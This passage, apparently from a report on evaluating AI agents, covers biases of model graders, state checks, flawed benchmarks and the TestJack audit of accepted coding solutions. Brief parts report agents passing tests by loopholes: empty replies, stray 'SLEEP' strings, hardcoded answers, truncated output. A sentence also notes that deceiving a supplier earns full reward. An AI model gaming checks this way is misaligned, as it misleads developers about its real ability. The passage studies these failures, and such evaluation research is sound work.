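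The form of the prompt also affects how well a grader matches the program. Asking for a separate score on each criterion, instead of a free-form verdict, improved one grader's match by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Another grader improved less, and its match got slightly worse on the hardest tasks.

The case for model graders goes back to the 2023 MT-Bench paper, which reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 80 to 85% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (81 to 82%) (figures as recounted in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The MT-Bench paper also described biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the grader's own answers, all of which researchers still study.

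Percentages like these can flatter a grader, because two judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.51 even though it agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons.

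Chance can't explain the whole difference. If both verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. The 84.9% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and the graders probably did badly on those.

A grader that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench, which tests whether a grader picks the answer people prefer, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether it picks the correct answer.

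### Four biases

**Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Testers measure it by showing the grader each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If only content matters, the first answer should win half the time. Norman and colleagues measured the distance from one half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. Small, cheap models tended to be the most biased, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083.

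Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had two of the strongest position biases, yet both gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons.

Position bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the same model's choice changed when the order of the summaries was swapped. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Such comparisons also determine how similar systems rank.

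The order of options can bias a grader even when it scores one answer at a time. A rubric is like a multiple-choice question, since the grader picks from a list of scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of that list had a significant effect across six graders and four datasets.

**Length bias** is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. It was a serious problem in 2023, but Norman and colleagues found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They used only one pairwise prompt, and a simple correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Even so, older warnings about long answers may not apply to current graders.

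**Self-preference** is a tendency to favour one's own answers. It is difficult to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer really is better. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and had two other models score every answer from 0 to 10. They then compared only answers whose scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model judged its own answer against such rivals in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own both times. From this they subtracted a baseline:

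$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is how often the model chose a particular answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its bias was −0.229 and it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

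The subtraction does not remove real quality differences that the two scoring models missed. When three experts grouped a set of deliberately difficult cases by quality, they agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. But the results vary too widely for it to be a general rule that graders favor their own outputs.

**Anchoring** is the influence of an earlier judgment on a later one. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models repeatedly score 20 fixed answers of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The prior score contained no information about the answer, but seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.706 points on the five-point scale,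 and the share of answers reaching the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.411 points and 14 percentage points.

The attempt number may account for part of the effect, because Kapetanovic and colleagues never added the score alone. For numerical scores, they tried a warning to disregard the extra information on only one model and task, and it did not reduce the effect. The warning did improve the accuracy result in a separate experiment, where models sorted a company's data into categories. Anchoring matters most for products in which an agent revises its work until a grader accepts it, because earlier scores can easily remain in the prompt.

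### When the error favours one system

Many tests ask only whether an attempt succeeded. Two rates then describe a grader. The true acceptance rate $t$ is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate $f$ is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. The difference between them is Youden's J:

$$J = t - f$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 accepts failures as readily as successes, so its verdicts contain no information. If a system truly succeeds at a rate $p$, the grader will report a success rate of

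$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + J\,p$$

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent both succeed on 50% of tasks, but the new version's failures look more convincing, so the grader accepts more of them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Judged success rate | 55% | 60% |
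| Corrected with the old version's rates | 50% | 57.1% |

The grader reports a 5-point improvement that does not exist, even though it correctly grades 85% of the old version's attempts and 80% of the new version's, which most people would consider respectable. A grader that accepted 75% of successes and 25% of failures for both versions would be less accurate, grading only 75% of attempts correctly, but it would report a 50% success rate for each version and correctly show no change.

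When the two rates are the same for both versions, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by J. If J is 0.70, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 7, and a difference of zero stays zero. When the rates differ between versions, the grader's scores can show a gain where there is none, or a loss where there is a gain.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer tries to correct the scores. The usual method is to measure $t$ and $f$ on attempts that people have checked, and then solve the equation above for $p$:

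$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{J}$$

With the old version's rates, the correction gives the right answer for the old version, (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50, but gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.571 for the new version. Dividing by 0.70 increases the false gain from 5 points to about 7.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the general rule. Let $D$ be the true improvement and $\delta$ the part of the judged improvement that comes from changes in the acceptance rates. The two errors are

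$$\text{uncorrected} = \delta - (1 - J_{\text{old}})\,D, \qquad \text{corrected} = \frac{\delta}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

The correction helps when the versions' success rates are far apart. If the new version succeeded on 80% of tasks, with the same acceptance rates as before, the grader would report a gain of 23 points instead of the true 30, and the correction would reduce the error from 7 points to about 3. The correction makes the comparison less accurate when the success rates are close, which is usually when a developer most needs precision.

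### Three graders and 35 coding agents

Li then measured how large these shifts are in practice, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All came from the same simple scaffold with different models and settings. They included 20 pairs of successive model versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Li chose before seeing any verdicts. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded each submission's proposed fixes for 250 tasks. They saw the problem description and the fix, but not the software tests, whose results were the standard for judging the verdicts. The main analysis excludes a fourth grading model, Claude Opus 5.5, because its provider stopped returning verdicts.

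The graders accepted most working fixes but also many failed ones. The median false acceptance rate was about 66% for two graders and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Rates varied widely between submissions, from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

False acceptance rose with the agent's capability. On the same tasks, the graders accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the graders' leniency toward it averaged 0.82. When Li later repeated this part of the study with eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, the correlation was 0.94.

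Three graders and 20 pairs of versions gave 60 comparisons, and in 32 of them Li detected an error that favoured one version over the other. In simulations of graders whose errors depended only on the task and the outcome, about 1% of comparisons met the same criterion.

The average error in a comparison was 3.8 points, which is large when half of the true differences between versions were below 5 points. One change to the scaffold and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, while the success rates from two of the graders rose significantly, by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

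Correcting the scores with the old version's acceptance rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The graders' values of J were mostly between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied any shift in their errors three- to fivefold. It also magnified sampling noise, but noise explains only part of the increase. For simulated graders with no bias towards either version, the error grew 1.7-fold, compared with 5.2-fold in the real data. Claude Opus 5.5's error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points, on the tasks that it did grade.

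The effect on decisions was milder. The graders' rankings of the 35 agents correlated fairly well with the tests' ranking (0.71 to 0.79), and no grader confidently preferred the worse of two versions. The most common mistake was overconfidence. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the grader's verdicts showed a significant improvement but the tests were inconclusive.

SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests, which could explain this pattern. If strong agents often write correct fixes that over-strict tests reject, Li's method counts a grader as wrong for correctly accepting them. To check this, Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, 175 fixes that the tests had rejected, along with the original developers' solution. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23.4% of the fixes, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. This makes faulty tests an unlikely explanation, although the evidence comes from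 another model and no human has reviewed the fixes.

Li's most dramatic result came from a similar disagreement about the standard. In *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, according to a check of the database's state. According to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, GPT-4o was 17.8 points better. The shop's policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times in each successful conversation, and GPT-4o only rarely. The database check doesn't test this rule, but the grader was told to consider the policy and often cited the rule when it rejected Claude's work. Those rejections may have been correct, strictly speaking, but they were based on a different standard from the benchmark's score.

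### Lenient models and strict rules

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared graders' verdicts with human judgments instead of test results. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents doing website tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents judged whether each attempt had succeeded. On a sample that two of them reviewed, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so even their judgments contain some error.

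Lù and colleagues report each grader's precision, which is the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded, and its recall, which is another name for the true acceptance rate. Recall divided by precision is the number of successes the grader reports for each real one.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
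| GPT-4o, with a text description of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same description | 68.8% | 81.6% | 1.19 |
| NNetNav, an earlier grader | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

All 12 model graders overestimated success, by 6% to 57%. The benchmarks' rules missed almost half of the successes and underestimated the total by a third. A rule written for one expected result will reject an agent that finds a different but equally valid listing on a shopping site. So if a lab replaces a rule with a model grader, its agent's score may rise by half or more even though the agent hasn't changed.

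*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) describes another model grader, WebJudge. Its success rates on the same trajectories differed from the experts' by 5.9 points on average, compared with 8.1 points for an existing model grader and 9.8 for the rules.

The graders in *AgentRewardBench* also had trouble with judgments subtler than whether an attempt succeeded. When GPT-4o mini flagged an attempt for unnecessary actions that could have unwanted side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

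Li found the same pattern in these trajectories as in the coding tasks. Every grader was more lenient than average with the failures of the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stricter with those of the weakest, Llama 3.3. The effect was smaller, about 5 to 7 points, and could be a coincidence because there were only four agents.

### Graders that can check the work

Li's coding graders could only read a proposed fix. A grader with tools could run the code, query the database or open the files the agent left behind, and this evidence might protect it from bias.

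Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four graders and five sets of tasks whose true outcomes a program could determine. Each grader could inspect the finished environment and the full trajectory. It judged every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process, but told each grader in the prompt that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

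The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the tasks. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database, and the grader checked the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived. It passed the attempt when there was no note but failed it when the note was included. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

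Three models, one of them also among the four graders, sorted the overturned verdicts by cause. For the two Claude graders, 67% to 75% of these verdicts were cases of what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller graders more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence. The Claude graders also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, although longer investigations may simply reflect harder cases.

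This is the same weakness as anchoring, but here the grader had access to evidence that could correct it. The experiment shows that the bias persists despite that access, but it doesn't measure how much the access reduces it. Rates tended to be lowest on tasks with clear evidence, such as SWE-bench Verified, where the grader could run tests.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. Adding a one-line instruction not to trust earlier reviews reduced these shares to 5% and 12%. Test designers can avoid the problem by leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt, but they then lose the help a correct one would give.

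### What the remedies fix

The simplest remedy for position bias is to show the grader each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of grader calls. For rubrics, the equivalent is to vary the order of the scores so that each appears equally often in each position. To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This cut the bias of the most affected models by an average of 31.5%.

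A panel of different graders can reduce the peculiarities of any one of them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate the sources of random variation in a benchmark score:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{mK}\right) + \frac{V_{\text{grader}}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ the number of answers per task, and $K$ the number of graders chosen from a panel of $P$. The bracketed part comes from differences between tasks, differences between a model's answers, and leftover noise. Its effect shrinks as the test gets longer. The last term comes from some graders being stricter than others, and only adding graders can reduce it.

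Their solution is to rotate the graders so that each scores an equal share of the answers, which costs no more than using a single grader. They tested this on MT-Bench, using the same five models as both contestants and graders. In repeated samples, a single grader's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time, compared with 20% under rotation. One cause of the instability was Qwen 2.5 7B, which rated itself joint first although the full panel ranked it last.

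Rotation brings the result closer to the panel's average opinion but does not reduce biases that all its members share. On *τ-bench*, Li's four graders erred in different directions, and requiring three of them to agree before accepting an attempt nearly eliminated the error in the comparison. On SWE-bench, all the graders were too lenient with strong agents, and a majority vote did not help. Verma and colleagues similarly found that, on their hardest tasks without a reference, a panel of six graders matched the program's scores no better than the best single grader. They describe a ceiling of 77 to 82% for all six, although the full results range from 69% to 85% depending on which model wrote the plans.

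Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They first change something that should not matter, such as an answer's formatting, and measure how far the scores move. They then shrink all scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that

$$\Pr\left[\,\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\,\right] \le \delta$$

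where $M(D)$ is the set of adjusted scores, $M(D')$ is the set after such a change, $\tau$ is the largest shift that the tester will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee covers only biases that someone has measured, on one set of answers. It limits how far the scores can move but doesn't make them more accurate. The formula sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so most of the protection must come from shrinking the scores toward the centre. Halving every score's distance from the centre halves the effect of a bias but also halves the real differences between systems. A grader that wrongly prefers one system will usually still prefer it afterwards.

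The only one of these remedies that deals directly with errors favouring one version is a paired audit. The tester draws a random sample of tasks and has people, or reliable software tests, check both versions' attempts at each. The grader's verdicts on all the tasks can then make the estimate more precise:

$$\hat{D} = \lambda\,\overline{(Z_{\text{new}} - Z_{\text{old}})}_{\text{all}} + \overline{\left[(H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\,(Z_{\text{new}} - Z_{\text{old}})\right]}_{\text{sample}}$$

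Here $Z$ is the grader's verdict and $H$ is the checked outcome, each 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\lambda$ is the weight the tester gives the grader. The second term measures the grader's error on this comparison and removes it, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, however biased the grader is.

The drawback is that the grader saves very little checking. With 80 audited coding tasks, its verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only about 5% in Li's study, and by 13% on the *AgentRewardBench* trajectories. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the tasks where their outcomes differ help show which is better, and graders did worse on those tasks. In Li's example, two versions differ by 5 points and have different outcomes on a quarter of 300 tasks. Detecting the 5-point difference reliably takes about 217 checked pairs of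 attempts without a grader, and 202 with a fairly good one.

Developers have little reason to use a model grader for a close comparison if software tests can check the outcome cheaply. For open-ended work, the alternative is usually human graders. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 short answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. An agent's trajectory takes far longer to read than a short answer and may require an expert, as Brown and colleagues point out. Fixed rules are cheap, but on the web tasks they missed nearly half of the valid solutions. A developer with hundreds of attempts at open-ended tasks will therefore need a model grader for most of them. Li advises using the grader's verdicts to decide which comparisons to audit, and basing the release decision on the audit.

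## How does an environment decide whether an agent succeeded?

Model graders often accept failed work, and paying people to check every attempt is too expensive. When a task changes something in an environment, a program can inspect the change. For example, the grader in *τ-bench* compares databases. This kind of check costs little and produces the same result every time, although that result can still be wrong.

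### The interaction loop

An interactive test repeats one cycle. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, for example the contents of every file and database, most of which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the next observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid f(h_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim O(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

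The history $h_t$ contains the instruction and everything that has happened since, including the agent's own reasoning. The model is $\pi$, and $f$ is the part of the scaffold that determines how much of the history the model receives at each step. The symbol $\sim$ means each item is drawn at random from a distribution, so two attempts at the same task can go differently.

The attempt stops at step $T$, when the agent declares it has finished, the environment reaches an end state (such as a lost game), or the budget $B$ runs out. The budget may limit actions, time, text or money.

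Most tests then use one of two objectives. The first is to reach a goal that a program can verify, within the budget:

$$J_{\text{goal}} = \Pr\left[\,G(s_T) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{t<T} c(a_t) \le B\,\right]$$

Here $G$ is a program that returns 1 if the final state meets the goal, and $c(a_t)$ is the cost of an action. The second is to collect as much reward as possible, such as points or profit:

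$$J_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t<T} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

Mathematically, a goal check is a special case of summed reward, with a single reward of 1 at the end for success. In practice, a goal check gives no credit for a half-finished task, while summed reward gives credit for partial progress. But a reward total often has no natural maximum, so it is hard to interpret without another agent's or a person's score for comparison.

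### Working software and websites

One task in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, asks the agent to remove any tracking data Amazon has saved in the web browser. The test software first restores the virtual machine to a saved state so that every attempt starts from the same point. The agent looks at the screen, navigates the browser's settings and deletes the cookies, the small records that websites use to recognize visitors. When the agent has finished, a script reads the browser's cookie database. The attempt passes if no cookie from amazon.com remains.

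Other state checks read rows in a shop's database, the contents of a saved spreadsheet, or the page a website now serves. Software tests are also state checks, since they examine how a program behaves after the agent edits it.

A state check uses a script to test the environment's final state, so nobody has to judge each attempt, and anyone who runs the script on the same state gets the same verdict. The agent's closing message and earlier reviewers' notes don't affect the result. Someone still has to decide which final states count as success, but they do this once, when writing the test, and other people can read the script and dispute that decision.

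As described, the cookie check would also pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of every website.

Newer tests of this kind often combine state checks with other evidence. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, and in 161 of them agents carry out office workflows through mock online services. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models on those workflows, passing 70.8% of them in all three attempts. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.2%.

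### Games with unstated rules

Unlike an office task, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the agent no information about what it has to do. The test is part of a series that measures how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation set up a small studio to make its 135 games, which use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and keeps 110 of them private.

At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent must work out for itself what the objects are, what the controls do to them, and what completes a level. The official prompt says only that the agent is playing a game and should try to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

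The game engine determines when a level is complete, and the score depends on how many actions the agent needed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took the one in the middle as the baseline $h$. If an even number of people had completed the level, it took whichever of the two middle ones had used more actions. An agent that completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions scores

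$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Squaring makes inefficiency expensive. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25% for the level, and at 100 actions it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that an agent may pass by luck. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

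Suppose an agent completes the first four of five levels. It matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and one and a half times as many on level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.44) / 15, or about 42%. The first term in the formula would have capped the score at 10/15, however efficiently the agent had played.

The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This saves money and has little effect on the agent's score, since finishing at that point would have earned only 4% of the level's credit.

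To make lucky wins rare, the studio tested levels with random play for up to a million steps and aimed to reject any that a random player would beat more than once in 10,000 tries. This makes it hard to get a high score without understanding the game.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% in ARC Prize's results table. A smaller system can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for an agent that uses an openly available model and runs offline on a single graphics card.

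Those results depend heavily on $f$, the part of the history the model sees. In the foundation's standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with both setups, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard-scaffold scores for three other models.

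| Model | Standard scaffold | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The set-up affects the systems' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard scaffold but below both OpenAI models when each system uses its most favourable set-up.

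OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game it described, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

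Both have a point. Comparing models on equal terms requires a common scaffold, but one that discards reasoning after every move also measures how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning. The higher score is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model with the provider's own settings. Nobody disputes which levels the agents completed. The disagreement is about what those results show about a model, which an objective check of success does not settle.

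With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra played efficiently as well as successfully. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

### Long-running simulations

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses the second objective. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. A model of demand determines what customers buy, and simulated time passes as the agent works. At the end, a program adds up the agent's cash and the value of its unsold stock.

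Individual steps are easy, but mistakes carry over. If the agent forgets an order or sends someone to stock the machine before the goods arrive, it loses sales and still owes the fee the next day. In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the single human participant. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. An average over a few long runs can hide a serious failure like this one.

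Scoring an agent by the total money it earns doesn't require a grader's subjective judgment, but a pricing strategy that succeeds against simulated customers might fail with real ones. A dollar gained by deceiving a supplier also counts the same as one earned honestly. Xuan and colleagues consider tests with this kind of persistent state comparatively underexplored, although deployed agents will have to stay reliable for longer than a single task.

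### How state checks go wrong

A bad check gives the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in popular agent tests and turned what they learned into a checklist. It rests on two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
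- **Outcome validity:** the check returns a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The researchers ran experiments to confirm the individual faults, but they chose well-known benchmarks and did the scoring themselves, so the counts aren't a survey of the field.

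Some checks accept work that has failed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the intruder tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, so a delay confirms the guess. The benchmark checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the command `SLEEP`. But the word can appear in the log even if the database never ran the command, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Correcting the check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by about 31 points because it varied the numbers it fed to a program but never their arrangement in memory.

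Other checks reject successful work. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and their scripts located page elements by name. When the sites changed their layouts, the scripts could no longer find those elements. By 2025, this had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered the browser score of UI-TARS, then a leading open agent, by 28 points. Frozen copies of the websites would have prevented this, but they would have been less current. A check can also reject good work from the day it is released if its author thought of only one acceptable result, as with the rules for web tasks that missed almost half of the successes in *AgentRewardBench*.

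One error rewards an agent for doing nothing. In 38% of *τ-bench*'s original airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

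Simple arithmetic shows what this does to the score. Let $u$ be the share of impossible requests in which the agent leaves the database alone, and $v$ its success rate on the feasible ones. Then

$$\text{score} = 0.38\,u + 0.62\,v$$

An agent that handles 60% of the impossible requests correctly but only 20% of the feasible ones could score 35% overall. So could one that handles 30% of the impossible requests and 38% of the feasible ones, even though it is much better at changing bookings and much worse at refusing. Reporting the two groups separately would show this difference, but it would not distinguish a refusal from silence. That requires checking for something that only an agent that understood the request would do, such as giving the reason for refusing.

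Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for state checks. The accepted states should include every result that a successful agent could produce. The check should cover what should stay the same as well as what should change, which would catch the agent that deletes every cookie. The goal should also be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by doing something trivial or nothing at all.

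They also recommend comparing agents with suitable baselines. An agent that does nothing is one of the easiest baselines to run, and it would have exposed the airline problem immediately. It would also have exposed a fault in WebArena, where a model grader accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A". This fault and loose text matching together inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

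### Checking accepted work a second time

A checklist finds faults that an expert can anticipate from a test's design, but agents produce many different solutions, and some will fail in ways nobody expected. TestJack, a system for coding benchmarks (Yao, Wang and colleagues, *TESTJACK*, 2026), therefore starts from the attempts that a benchmark has already accepted.

It uses the task description, the agent's solution and the reference solution that comes with the benchmark. For each accepted solution $s$, it looks for a "witness test" $t$ that meets three conditions:

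$$t \text{ checks a requirement of the task}, \qquad t(\text{reference}) = \text{pass}, \qquad t(s) = \text{fail}$$

The first two conditions guard against different errors. A model that writes a test from the description alone may misunderstand what the program should do, and running the test on the reference solution exposes many of these mistakes. But if the model looked only for differences from the reference, it would penalize harmless choices, such as the wording of an error message when the task didn't specify it.

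An audit proceeds in these steps:

1. An AI agent sets up three copies of the software: one with the solution under review, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The last shows which official tests pass before anybody has fixed anything and therefore prove nothing.
2. The agent breaks the task description into individual requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It searches the solution for likely faults. For instance, it looks for code that the official tests never run, or expected answers written directly into the program.
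4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test and runs it on both solutions.
5. A second AI agent reviews the tests, treating the task description as the only authority, and rejects those that demand something the task did not ask for.

If at least one surviving test fails on the solution, TestJack overturns the pass.

One task was to make a programming language support assigning values to part of a list in steps, including backwards. A solution passed all the official tests, which copied values from one list into another, but it fails when the two are the same list. Reversing the list [1, 2, 3] onto itself should give [3, 2, 1]. The solution overwrites the last item with 1 before reading the 3, producing [1, 2, 1]. In another task, compressed data had to come out smaller than before. When it didn't, the agent's code cut off the end of the data. This passed a test that compared only the lengths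 but left a file that no program could open.

Yao and colleagues used TestJack, with GPT-5.5 as the auditor, to check 4,487 accepted attempts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It overturned 1,545 of those acceptances (34.4%). Across all attempts, including those that had already failed, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Accepted attempts | Overturned | Share overturned | Success rate before | Success rate after |
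|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the overturned attempts. Without it, the overturned share falls to 18.6%, so "one in three" applies to this mixture of benchmarks, not to coding tests in general. DeepSWE's poor result is still surprising, because its makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weak ones that other benchmarks take from old software projects. But its tasks are long, and a task with more requirements gives an agent more chances to miss one. A single missed case overturns a pass, even if the rest of the work is good and a programmer could fix the fault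 in minutes.

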